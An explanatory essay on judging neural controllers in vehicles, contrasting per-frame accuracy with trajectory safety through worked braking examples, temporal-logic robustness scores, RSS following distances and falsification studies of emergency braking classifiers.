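# Judging a neural controller: accuracy of each decision or safety of the whole trajectory

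## How a neural network controls a vehicle, and what it means for it to be wrong

A neural controller is a trained neural network whose output affects the motion of a machine. In a car, the output may be a steering angle or a label such as "obstacle" that triggers the brakes. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. A training procedure sets these parameters from recorded examples, without anyone writing down the network's behaviour rule by rule. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN, a small network that steered a vehicle on public roads, and networks now do some or all of the driving in commercial robotaxis and some consumer cars.

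Such networks make mistakes, and engineers have two tests for whether one is good enough. A network can pass one and fail the other. In the first, engineers compare each output with the correct answer and report the share that match. In the second, they watch the vehicle and check whether it ever gets into a dangerous state, such as contact with another road user.

### One turn of the control loop

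NVIDIA's steering network of 2016 makes a good first example because it has so few parts. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained it to take a single image from a forward-facing camera and return a steering command, 30 times a second. The command is the number 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. A bend with a radius of 100 metres gives 0.01 and a straight road gives zero. (With r itself, driving straight would need an infinite number.)

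In each cycle of the control loop, the camera captures a frame and the network computes a steering command from it. An actuator, here the steering motor, carries out the command. The car travels a short way along the resulting curve, and the camera captures the next frame from the car's new position and heading.

Before any road test, the NVIDIA team ran this loop in a simulator that played back video from a human-driven car. For each frame, the simulator used the network's command and a model of the vehicle's dynamics to work out where the car would be. It then imitated the last step of the loop by warping the next frame so that the road appeared as it would from that position.

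Driving differs from ordinary image recognition because each output affects the next input. A network that mislabels one photograph can still label the next correctly, but if it steers a car slightly too far left, the next image shows the road from the wrong place. Engineers call the controller and the vehicle together a closed loop. In an open-loop test, they feed the network recorded data, and its outputs don't affect what it receives next. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company's account of its own methods, likens that kind of test to walking into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but never reacts. NVIDIA's simulator is somewhere between the two, because the view responds to the steering but the other cars repeat what they did when they were filmed.

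### Networks that steer and networks that recognise

Many networks in cars do not output commands. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, study a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. Its network is an image classifier, which assigns each camera image a label from a fixed set, here obstacle or no obstacle. Radar measures the distance to anything within 30 metres. Beyond that range, the system relies on the camera and enters a warning state when the network detects an obstacle.

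A fixed rule then uses the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle to compute the time left before a collision, and selects one of four modes. In safe mode, the car continues as normal. In warning mode, the driver ought to brake. If the driver does nothing, braking mode slows the car automatically. Once a crash is unavoidable, collision mitigation mode applies the brakes fully to limit the damage.

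Some networks classify images, and a fixed rule uses the label to select a mode that operates the brakes. A wrong label can select the wrong mode and so cause a braking error. The term neural controller therefore covers both these networks and networks that steer the vehicle.

Steering has no single correct answer, unlike the question of whether a picture contains a car, which is clear apart from some awkward cases. Two careful drivers will take the same bend on slightly different lines, so NVIDIA's engineers treated whatever the human driver had done as the answer the network should match.

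Vehicles on the road today mix the two designs. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) list steering and throttle commands, waypoints for the car to pass through, and entire planned paths among the possible outputs. They complain that "end-to-end", the usual name for systems trained as a whole from sensor data to driving, is overloaded because many such systems keep recognisable internal steps. In Waymo's mixed design, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one part of the model combines camera, lidar and radar data into a description of nearby objects, another generates candidate paths, and a separate validation layer checks each path. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the British company Wayve trains a single network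 for the entire driving task, and Tesla has replaced its older modular code with an end-to-end design. All of these systems close the loop in the same way, regardless of how many networks they use.

### State, plant and trajectory

Control engineers describe closed loops with a few terms, and the example of a car approaching a stationary obstacle on a straight road is enough to explain them.

The plant is the physical system under control, here the car and its surroundings, which engineers describe with equations of motion. The state is the set of quantities they need to predict what happens next. For this car, the state consists of the gap to the obstacle, the speed, and the mode, which is either cruising or braking. While the car cruises, its speed stays constant and the gap shrinks steadily. While it brakes, its speed falls at a fixed rate and the gap shrinks more and more slowly.

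Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and the obstacle is 60 metres ahead. After one second the gap is 40 metres and the brakes come on, reducing the speed by 8 metres per second every second. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so it stops 15 metres short of the obstacle. The full sequence of states, from 60 metres away and moving to 15 metres away and stationary, is a trajectory. If the brakes come on one second later, the same starting state leads to a different trajectory, in which the car has only 20 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 32 km/h.

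(Driving engineers also say "trajectory" for a path that a planning program proposes. In the argument over standards the word means the states that the vehicle actually passes through.)

In the example, gap and speed vary smoothly, but the mode jumps from cruising to braking, and different equations then apply. Engineers call a model with both smooth changes and jumps a hybrid system. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) describe the plant this way in *Verisig*, a method for proving that systems with neural controllers are safe. Their description has a finite number of modes, equations of motion for each, and conditions under which the system may switch between them. The emergency braking system of Dreossi and colleagues has four modes, compared with the toy car's two.

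If the toy car uses a classifier and brakes when the label changes to "obstacle", the network affects the car's motion only through the timing of that change. A wrong label can make the car brake late, fail to brake, or brake when the road is empty.

### Labelled examples and wrong outputs

To train a network, engineers collect inputs, pair each one with the answer they want, and let an algorithm adjust the parameters until the outputs come close to those answers. For the NVIDIA network, the inputs were single video frames from about 72 hours of human driving, and the answers were the driver's steering commands at those moments. The algorithm minimised the average squared difference between the network's command and the driver's. The team found that a car trained only on good driving would slowly drift off the road, so they added artificially shifted and rotated images, each paired with a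 steering command that would return the car to the correct position and direction within two seconds.

A classifier's answers are labels. In a second experiment, Dreossi and colleagues trained a network to label road images "cow" or "not cow", so that a simulated car would brake for cows. They trained it on 80 per cent of a thousand images and tested it on the rest, where it reached 95 per cent accuracy.

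A misclassification is a label that differs from the correct one. It can be a false positive, such as reporting a cow where there is none, or a false negative, such as missing a cow. The error rate is the total number of both kinds divided by the number of test images. A steering network outputs commands, not labels, so it can't misclassify in this strict sense, but its command can differ from the reference command by a small or large amount.

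An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies it. Fooling a classifier does not necessarily cause a crash, although these inputs caused alarm about networks in vehicles. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested representative earlier attacks in a closed loop and found that none caused a collision or a traffic violation. Attacks designed to take the whole vehicle into account were considerably more effective.

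### The question, and who asks it

If the network produces a wrong output, is the system incorrect at that moment, or only if the vehicle later reaches a dangerous state?

If the toy car's classifier processes 30 frames a second, the rate of the NVIDIA system, then at 20 metres per second each missed frame brings the car about 67 centimetres closer to the obstacle before braking begins. If the classifier misses the obstacle for 30 frames in a row, the car still stops 15 metres short of it. If it misses 60, the car crashes. An evaluator who judges each output separately would count 30 errors in the drive that ended safely, starting with the first frame, while one who judges the whole trajectory would count none.

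High classifier accuracy doesn't show that the vehicle is safe, either. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) retrained a classifier on images that an earlier version had misclassified. Two variants reached about 92 per cent accuracy on validation images. With either one in the braking system, the car still hit an obstacle in a position they had identified as troublesome, though at a lower speed than before because it detected the obstacle and braked earlier. This was one system in a deliberately difficult test, so the result gives little indication of how often such crashes would happen. Still, retraining improved the trajectory without making it safe, and neither the number of correct labels nor a record of whether the car crashed would reveal that.

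Machine-learning evaluators usually hold back some labelled examples and measure the error of the network's outputs on them. Ivanov and colleagues describe the traditional aim as a bound on the generalisation error, the expected difference between a network's error on its training examples and its error on test examples. They add that tight bounds are hard to get for the large networks used in practice. Another problem, according to Guan and colleagues, is that perception modules may optimise detection scores that are only weakly related to planning. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) finds that training objectives in end-to-end driving research are shifting from perception accuracy towards consistency with planning and safety.

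Control engineers measure how the vehicle moves. The NVIDIA simulator recorded the car's distance from the centre of the lane, its yaw (the direction it pointed) and how far it had travelled. Whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the centre, the simulator logged a human intervention and moved the car back. Bojarski and colleagues counted each intervention as six seconds without autonomy, so ten interventions in a 600-second test gave a score of 90 per cent autonomy. They trained the network to match the driver's steering in each frame, but their published evaluation reports no frame-by-frame error.

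Researchers in formal verification try to prove mathematically that a system meets its requirements. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, divide the field into work on the learned component alone, where requirements constrain the network's outputs, and work on the whole system with its physical dynamics, where they constrain the states of the physical system being controlled. The choice matters in practice because a proof needs an exact requirement. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, ask how to specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and find it much easier to specify that a vehicle must keep a minimum distance from everything around it.

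Safety assessors at companies and regulators decide whether a vehicle may go on the road, and they tend to look at harm over many miles. Waymo says that it releases a new version of its driving software only after confirming the "absence of unreasonable risk" under its safety framework. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies the company offers to support requests for regulatory exemptions, compares collision rates across its fleet and counts emergency-braking activations and harsh accelerations. These last two are signs that a car may have come close to trouble, rather than wrong outputs or crashes, and Tesla uses them as substitutes for collisions, which are rarer.

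Assessors also judge whole trajectories, but less strictly than some verification researchers. A researcher who requires that the car never touch an obstacle will reject a system if a single trajectory ends in contact. An assessor can accept a collision rate above zero, because ruling out "unreasonable" risk still allows some risk.

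## The two standards defined, and a braking example in which they disagree

Evaluators, verification researchers and safety assessors write requirements that differ in whether they apply to a single output or a whole trajectory, and in whether they allow some fraction of failures or none.

### Accuracy over a distribution of inputs

Per-decision accuracy is the probability that a network's output matches the correct answer on an input drawn at random from a stated distribution. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) sets out this definition for perception in cars. The task is a function T that gives the correct answer T(x) for every input x, and the network is a function C that approximates T. A misperception is a frame x for which C(x) differs from T(x). The error rate is the probability of a misperception, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. For steering networks,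 engineers instead use the expected value of a loss, such as the squared difference between the network's command and the reference command.

An accuracy figure means little without the distribution of frames it was measured on. A detector that never reports an obstacle is 99.9 per cent accurate if one frame in a thousand contains one, and zero per cent accurate if every frame does. Salay and colleagues use the frames that occur while the car drives with the network being judged, since its errors can change which frames come next. Nobody can test on the full distribution, so in practice the figure is an average over a finite sample, with a margin of error.

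### Properties of the network alone

An input-output property is a guarantee about outputs. Ivanov and colleagues state the task of proving one as their Problem 1. Given a network h, a condition ξ on its inputs y and a condition ψ on its outputs u, show that:

if ξ(y) holds and u = h(y), then ψ(u) holds.

The claim covers every input that meets the condition, however rare, so it does not depend on a distribution over inputs. It also does not depend on labelled examples or the plant.

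The usual example is ACAS Xu, a system under development to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its designers first computed a very large table of advice, and researchers then proposed compressing it about a thousandfold into 45 small neural networks. Once a second, one of these networks receives the distance to an intruding aircraft, the angles between the two aircraft and their speeds. It returns a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means do nothing. In φ3, a property from the early work, the input condition is that the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, and the output condition is that the network outputs a turn.

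A network could satisfy φ3 and still be useless. If its advice alternated every second between a weak left turn and a weak right turn, every output would meet the condition, but the aircraft would fly almost straight at the intruder. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that a proof of safety has to account for how the aircraft responds to each turn and for later changes in the advice. They analysed the networks and the aircraft together, assuming perfect sensors, turns that begin at once and an intruder that flies straight on. These assumptions favoured the system, but Bak and Tran still found encounters in which the original networks let the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

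### Properties of the whole trajectory

Bak and Tran were testing trajectory safety, which Ivanov and colleagues state in a more general form as Problem 2. If X₀ stands for the starting states and x(t) for the state at time t, the task is to show that:

if ξ(X₀) holds, then ψ(x(t)) holds for all t ≥ 0.

Here ξ defines the permitted starting states and ψ excludes the unsafe set. The states x(t) are those of the closed loop, so an output affects whether the standard is met only through the motion it produces. Bak and Tran permit every starting state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart.

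In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) study a robot that steers by laser scanner. They call a trajectory safe if the robot's position is outside every obstacle at every time step, and they compute which starting states guarantee this. For the toy car of the previous section, travelling at 20 metres per second with a perfect detector and instant brakes, those would be all the states with a gap of more than 25 metres.

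Requiring a result from every starting position can matter as much as judging trajectories instead of outputs. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise for learning algorithms, a network has to get an underpowered car up a hill. By convention, the network has solved the task if it averages a reward of at least 90 over 100 consecutive trials. Ivanov and colleagues required a reward of at least 90 from every permitted starting position, from −0.6 to −0.4. They proved that the network met this requirement for all starts from −0.59 upwards. At −0.6 they found a trial that earned only 88, which fails their requirement, although a few such trials would barely change an average.

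Requiring every trajectory to be safe can be too strict when the plant behaves randomly. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, object that such an analysis marks a system as unsafe even if its chance of reaching the unsafe set is minute. They instead compute an upper bound on that chance. Unsafe states get a probability of one, and any other state gets the average of the probabilities of its possible next states, weighted by how likely each state is under the action the network chooses. They applied the method to aircraft networks loosely inspired by the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. The bound covers whole trajectories but allows a share of failures, which is close to what a safety assessor works with.

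| | A share may fail | None may fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Single outputs** | Per-decision accuracy | Input-output property |
| **Whole trajectories** | Probability of reaching the unsafe set | Trajectory safety |

The dispute over standards is usually between the top-left and bottom-right cells of this table, so the two sides differ on both dimensions.

### A formula and a score for each trajectory

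Engineers often write trajectory requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. A formula starts from comparisons such as "gap > 0" and joins them with "not", "and" and "until". Two useful abbreviations follow from these, G for "always" and F for "eventually", each with a time interval attached. The requirement that a car keep a positive distance from an obstacle for T seconds is:

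G{0, T} (gap > 0).

*Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* has a formula of the same form for its emergency braking system, but with a minimum distance of 2 metres.

A trajectory either satisfies such a formula or violates it, and that verdict does not distinguish a near miss from a wide margin. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, developed a numerical alternative, the robustness score. For "gap > 0", the score at any instant is the gap. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) lists the rules for combining scores. "And" takes the smaller of two scores. "Always" takes the smallest score in the interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. A trajectory with a positive score satisfies the formula,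 and one with a negative score violates it.

The toy car that stopped 15 metres short of the obstacle therefore scores 15. The run in which it braked a second later, 5 metres too late to stop, scores −5 if the simulation lets the car pass through the obstacle. The robustness score is a minimum over time, so safe driving at other moments can't offset a collision, whereas accuracy is an average over frames, in which many good frames can outweigh a few bad ones.

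### Safe until when

The T in the formula is the horizon. Problem 2 and the definition that Sun and colleagues use both cover all future time, but actual checks often cover less. For example, Ivanov and colleagues verified that a simulated drone would not hit any obstacles in a scenario that lasted 30 steps.

A claim with a bounded horizon can be true of a car that is about to crash. Suppose a car drives at a steady 20 metres per second towards an obstacle 160 metres away. After 7 seconds the gap is 20 metres, so the trajectory satisfies G{0, 7} (gap > 0) with a score of 20, well above zero. But the gap is now shorter than the car's stopping distance, so even if the controller's outputs are perfect from then on and the car brakes fully, it hits the obstacle 1.4 seconds later.

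Engineers can deal with this by lengthening the horizon or by adding a condition on the final state, for example that the gap must still exceed the stopping distance. If the obstacle never moves, a bounded horizon is also enough as long as it lasts until the car has stopped. Motorway traffic has no such natural end point. The braking example below has one, because every version ends in a stop or a collision within about four seconds.

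### Seventeen missed frames, and eighteen

The toy car is again travelling at 20 metres per second, and the obstacle becomes visible at 60 metres. This time the detector runs at 10 frames a second, so the car covers 2 metres between frames. The brakes latch, so they come on at the first frame labelled "obstacle" and stay on until the car stops, even if later labels differ. They take effect at once and, as before, stop the car in 25 metres (its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration, or 400/16).

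The detector receives a frame every 2 metres, starting at a gap of 60 metres. A first detection at 26 metres stops the car with 1 metre to spare, but one at 24 metres comes too late. The car therefore stops in time if the detector is right on any one of the 18 frames from 60 metres down to 26, even if it is wrong on the other 17.

If the detector misses the first k frames, the car stops 35 − 2k metres from the obstacle. Each miss lowers the robustness score by 2 metres, so the score is 1 after 17 misses and −1 after 18. With 18 misses, the car reaches the obstacle at 4 metres per second, about 14 km/h. If the car had to stay at least 2 metres from the obstacle, the detector could miss at most the first 16 frames.

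If this approach came at the end of an hour's drive of about 36,000 frames, with every other label correct, the detector that missed 17 frames would be right 99.953 per cent of the time, and the car would stop. With 18 misses, accuracy would be 99.950 per cent, and the car would crash. A detector that missed the obstacle all the way in would make 30 errors, giving an accuracy of 99.917 per cent and a collision at 72 km/h. High accuracy therefore does not imply a safe trajectory. A trajectory can also be safe when accuracy is low, since the detector in the car that stopped was right on less than 6 per cent of the 18 frames that mattered.

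The timing of an error can also make it harmless. Once the brakes have latched, the detector could mislabel every remaining frame without affecting the car. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* reports a comparable contrast between two errors by an image classifier, which would count equally in an error total. The classifier mislabeled one image of a vehicle too far away to be a hazard, and another of a vehicle slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough to threaten a collision.

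### The same accuracy with different risks

Suppose the detector is 99 per cent accurate on frames that contain the obstacle. A crash requires 18 misses in a row. If errors are independent from frame to frame, the probability of that is 0.01¹⁸, or 10⁻³⁶. But if each error lasts for a whole approach, so that the detector misses one obstacle in a hundred all the way in, the car crashes on 1 per cent of approaches. A test on unrelated photographs would give 99 per cent accuracy in both cases, because it doesn't measure how long an error lasts.

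The cases in between depend on r, the probability that the detector, having missed one frame, also misses the next. If the detector misses 1 per cent of frames overall, the probability that it misses 18 in a row is 0.01 × r¹⁷. When r is 0.5, a run of misses lasts two frames on average, and the car crashes on about 8 approaches in 100 million. When r is 0.9, the average run lasts ten frames, or one second, and the car crashes on about one approach in 600.

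Persistent errors are easy to explain physically. *PEM* (2023), a method for modelling perception errors in virtual tests, accounts for an object's size, colour and material, and whether something else hides it. Lidar and radar do worse on dark or non-reflective surfaces, so a dark car can be hard to detect throughout the approach. But sensors generally do better close up, so a miss at 60 metres need not last until 26 metres.

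Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the effect of such gaps in simulation. They bypassed the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and gave the rest of the system a list of nearby objects. The simulated car followed another vehicle towards a red light. They left that vehicle off the list at random intervals, using a two-state process much like the one above to control how often it disappeared and for how long.

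The share of runs without a collision rose as detection frequency increased to about 75 per cent, then levelled off. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. Even with a low detection frequency, the car could avoid a collision if each gap was short. The 75 per cent figure comes from one version of Apollo in one kind of manoeuvre, with error patterns the researchers invented, so it does not show what detection frequency a real car needs. The effect of long gaps is what one would expect from the arithmetic.

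### One false alarm

A single false alarm can cause a collision, even though the toy car could survive 17 misses. Suppose the road ahead is empty and the car's detector reports an obstacle in one frame. The brakes latch and the car stops in 25 metres. Another car is following 15 metres behind at the same speed, with equally good brakes and a driver who takes one second to react. The following car travels 20 metres before braking and another 25 while braking, so it needs 45 metres to stop. It has only 40, the 15-metre gap plus the 25 metres that the front car covers. It hits the front car after about 2.4 seconds, at a relative speed of 8 metres per second (29 km/h).

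If "gap" means the distance ahead, the formula G{0, T} (gap > 0) does not cover this crash. Engineers would have to require that the gap ahead and the gap behind both stay positive. A formula joined by "and" takes the smaller of its two parts' scores, so the trajectory then scores −5. The driver behind was following too closely, and a gap of a little over 20 metres would have been enough to avoid contact. Trajectory safety counts the contact regardless of who is to blame.

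False alarms also make the simple latch impractical. If the detector is 99 per cent accurate on empty road too, with independent errors, it will trigger an emergency stop every ten seconds on average. Requiring three detections in a row before the car brakes raises the average time between false stops to about 28 hours. But the last useful detections are then those at 30, 28 and 26 metres, so the detector can miss 15 frames at the start of an approach instead of 17. A false alarm that lasts three or more frames, perhaps from a shadow, would still trigger a stop.

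Under the three-frame rule, whether the car brakes depends on the order of the errors. A detector that misses 15 frames and then gets three right stops the car, although its accuracy over the approach is only 17 per cent. If a detector repeatedly gets two frames right and misses the third, it never triggers the brakes, even though its accuracy is 67 per cent.

Piazzoni and colleagues found a similar dependence on the rest of the system in simulations where a pedestrian walked across the car's path. They gave Apollo a correct detection in every frame but sometimes made it lose track of the pedestrian, so that it treated the next detection as a new object. As the chance of losing track approached one half, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it failed to predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path and did not brake. In another test, with a pedestrian standing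 in the road, the car behaved unsafely even with little or no perception error. The researchers attributed this to a weakness in Apollo's driving policy, the part of the system that decides what to do.

### From a frame error rate to a crash rate

To calculate a crash rate from a frame error rate, engineers therefore need to know how errors cluster, when they occur, whether they are misses or false alarms, and how the rest of the system responds to them. Salay and colleagues did such a calculation for a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, with a lidar-based detector running at 10 frames a second.

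The brakes in their system do not latch, so losing sight of the vehicle ahead interrupts the braking. They found from physics and simulation that the shortest dangerous interruption lasts 0.48 seconds, which they rounded up to 5 frames. The system has a tracker, software that remembers an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A crash therefore takes at least 14 missed frames. The misses need not be consecutive, but some patterns of 14 or more are harmless. For example, two separate runs of nine misses do not interrupt the braking for long enough to cause a crash.

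On 1,479 ordinary frames from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, the detector missed the vehicle ahead 5.2 per cent of the time. Salay and colleagues raised this to 6.7 per cent to allow for sampling error. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. At that rate, if the misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames is about 1 in 87,000.

For crowded scenes, the researchers calculated a probability of about 1 in 500. These scenes make up less than 5 per cent of driving but account for nearly nine-tenths of the total calculated risk. The detector's measured miss rate in crowds was 4.5 per cent, slightly lower than elsewhere, but the researchers had only 67 crowded frames, so they used a rate of 11 per cent to allow for the small sample. Most of the calculated risk therefore comes from uncertainty about the detector's behaviour in crowds, and more test frames might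 remove much of it.

Adding more ordinary test frames would not settle whether the errors are independent. Salay and colleagues consider the independence assumption appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. The chance of 14 misses is then close to the chance of one. Even at the ordinary miss rate of 6.7 per cent, this would happen in about one approach in 15 instead of one in 87,000, and the miss rate for an unusual car is probably higher.

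## The argument for specifying safety over trajectories, premise by premise

Salay and colleagues could turn a miss rate into a crash rate only by adding facts about the brakes, the tracker and the way errors cluster. Some verification researchers conclude that engineers should start with a requirement for the whole vehicle, then judge the network by whether the vehicle meets it.

In 2017 Seshia and colleagues wrote that a formal specification of a learned component "may be unnecessary". They wanted engineers to specify the behaviour of the entire system instead, or at least of a part large enough to specify precisely. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* adds that an adversarial example can fool a car's network without causing harm. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, warn that a safe network does not automatically make the whole vehicle safe.

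Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. Harm lies in physical states, such as a collision, and not in a network's outputs.
2. Nobody can write an exact specification of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels.
3. Some wrong outputs are harmless.
4. Outputs that each look acceptable can combine into a crash.
5. Engineers can write the end-to-end requirement and check whether a system meets it.

A vehicle can be safe without a perfect network if some wrong outputs are harmless. Checking outputs one at a time is not enough if outputs that are acceptable on their own can add up to a crash. The remaining premises concern what is worth specifying and what engineers can specify.

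In the latest version of their paper, Seshia and his co-authors make a weaker claim that is easier to defend. They no longer call a component specification unnecessary. They advise engineers to specify the system first, then derive from that specification constraints on the perception component's inputs and outputs that guarantee the system-level requirement. These constraints are only a partial specification and need not be human-readable. In the 2017 version, they also expected the minimum-distance requirement to be straightforward to write. They keep the example in the latest version but warn of "many nuances" in specifying, modelling and verifying even an emergency braking system.

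### Harm and blame

It is hard to deny that harm lies in physical states, since a wrong label in a computer's memory injures nobody. But engineers want to judge the controller, and a collision may be another driver's fault. If a lorry runs into the back of a car waiting at a red light, the car's trajectory enters the unsafe set although its controller did nothing wrong. No controller could meet a requirement to avoid all contact regardless of what other drivers do.

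In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed an answer called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which tries to put human judgements about fault into mathematical form. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) counts 34 definitions of safe distances, times and procedures in RSS. These definitions serve five rules. A car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or take right of way that others have not given it. It must be careful where visibility is limited, and it must avoid any collision that it can avoid without causing another.

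For the rule about hitting someone from behind, RSS defines a minimum following distance:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car, ρ is the rear driver's response time, and a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at no more than B. (If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.)

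By this formula, the driver behind was at fault in the earlier example, where a false alarm stopped a car on an empty road and the car behind hit it. Both cars were travelling at 20 metres per second and could brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the driver behind took one second to react. If that driver was not accelerating during that second, the minimum gap d is 20 + 25 − 25, or 20 metres. The actual gap was 15 metres, so the driver behind broke the rule. Allowing for an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared during the response time raises the minimum to 26.25 metres.

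RSS lets engineers forbid only the collisions that a vehicle causes by breaking a rule. Since the rules concern distances and speeds, this is still a requirement on trajectories, and the premise about harm still holds in an amended form. But the front car in the example stopped for no reason and broke none of the first four rules. It might have broken the rule about avoidable collisions, but only if its software could have predicted that stopping would cause a crash. A standard based on blame could therefore pass a car that is repeatedly hit because of its false alarms.

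RSS also depends on perception. As Volk and colleagues point out, nobody can guarantee that a car will keep its distance from a vehicle it has failed to detect. Engineers need a separate bound on perception error, which perception contracts are meant to provide.

### No formula for a pedestrian

The number of possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has more than four million digits. An exact specification of a pedestrian detector would give the right answer for each of them. According to the later paper by Seshia and colleagues, writing one would require a formal definition of each type of road user, which they consider extremely difficult if not impossible. The definition of a pedestrian would have to include someone in a wheelchair and someone half hidden by a van, but exclude a life-size photograph of a person on a bus shelter.

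*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reaches a similar view. Aviation engineers traditionally refine a system's requirements into requirements for each item, then check each item against its own. The paper argues that requirements cannot be refined to the level of a neural network, and that the aviation software standard DO-178C does not apply to one. It proposes gathering evidence that the overall system is safe, without refining requirements for individual items.

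An evaluator might reply that counting errors doesn't require a formula, because people can label the pedestrians in photographs and they mostly agree. Seshia and colleagues themselves note that in machine learning, labelled data is often the only specification. Labels cover only the images that someone has labelled, so they can support an estimated error rate but not a proof about every possible image. The premise therefore rules out a proof that a detector is always right, but it gives no reason to stop measuring accuracy.

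Engineers can also write useful conditions without defining a pedestrian. A later version of *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* reduces the search for adversarial examples to three constraints. The altered input must belong to a permitted set, lie within a chosen distance of the original image, and change the model's behaviour by at least a chosen amount. If no input meets all three, the model is robust around the original image. This test assumes the original label is correct and doesn't cover images unlike the original.

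The premise is weakest for controllers that don't receive images. Researchers had no difficulty writing input-output properties such as φ3 for the ACAS Xu networks, whose inputs are a few numbers.

### Errors that do no harm

Experiments directly support the premise that some errors are harmless. Ordinary adversarial examples are made by slightly changing pixels, whether or not a camera would record the result. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* instead recommends semantic adversarial examples, which are made by changing the scene, for example by moving a car or dimming the light. It recommends looking for errors that make the whole system violate its requirement.

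Dreossi and colleagues searched for them in their simulated emergency braking system using a method they call compositional falsification. Falsification is a search for a trajectory that violates the requirement. It can show that a system is unsafe but cannot prove that it is safe. The method is compositional because it analyses the vehicle and the classifier separately before recombining them.

In this case the obstacle was a stationary vehicle. The car could start at any speed up to 40 miles per hour and any distance up to 60 metres from it, and the distance always had to stay above zero.

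Dreossi and colleagues first replaced the classifier with an imaginary one that was always right, and simulated the car to find the starting states from which it stopped in time. They then repeated this with a classifier that was always wrong. The classifier made no difference for starting states from which the car stopped in time in both cases or crashed in both. They call the remaining states, which were safe with the perfect classifier but unsafe with the always-wrong one, the region of uncertainty. Because the system uses radar within 30 metres, they only had to look for this region among starting states beyond that distance.

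This comparison assumes that a classifier does the most damage when it is always wrong. This is plausible here because there is always a vehicle ahead, so the only possible error is to miss it. The assumption is less reliable for false alarms, because a car that always detects a phantom obstacle never sets off, while one that detects it occasionally may brake suddenly in traffic.

They started with pictures of a car on a two-lane desert road and varied its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. Scaling each variable from 0 to 1 gave a cube of possible pictures, from which they picked 1,000 evenly spread points. They generated the picture for each point and ran two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on it. They then fitted a simpler function to the results to predict where each network would fail. On 300 random test pictures, its predictions differed from AlexNet's results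 8.7 per cent of the time and from Inception-v3's 17.3 per cent of the time. The function was a rough approximation, but they used it only to suggest candidates, which they then tested in the full simulation.

AlexNet tended to miss the car ahead when it was in the middle of the road and not in one of the lanes. Dreossi and colleagues paired such pictures with starting states from the region of uncertainty. Some of AlexNet's errors led to a crash, and they labelled others benign:

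| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Robustness score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 | Crash |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 | Crash |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 | Crash |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 | Stops in time |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 | Stops in time |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 | Stops in time |

To check that the errors had caused the crashes, they moved the car in the picture to one side, where they expected AlexNet to recognise it, and left the speed and distance unchanged. The score rose from −23.86 to 9.09 for the start at 27 mph, and from −24.38 to 12.41 for the start at 31 mph.

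Inception-v3 also made an isolated error on a picture of a car 4.88 metres away. The error had no effect, because the system ignores the classifier at that distance. Calling the situation safe would still be misleading, because from 4.88 metres the controlled car crashes at any starting speed between 4 and 40 mph, even with a perfect classifier.

In the second system Dreossi and colleagues tested, the simulated car that brakes for cows, the network alone triggered the brakes. They varied the cow's sideways position by up to 4 metres, its rotation and the amount of red in the image, then ran simulations with the pictures the network got wrong. Most of these runs ended in a collision, a worse result than the first system's. How many errors are harmless therefore depends on what backup the vehicle has. Neither experiment gives a general figure, because the researchers report selected cases.

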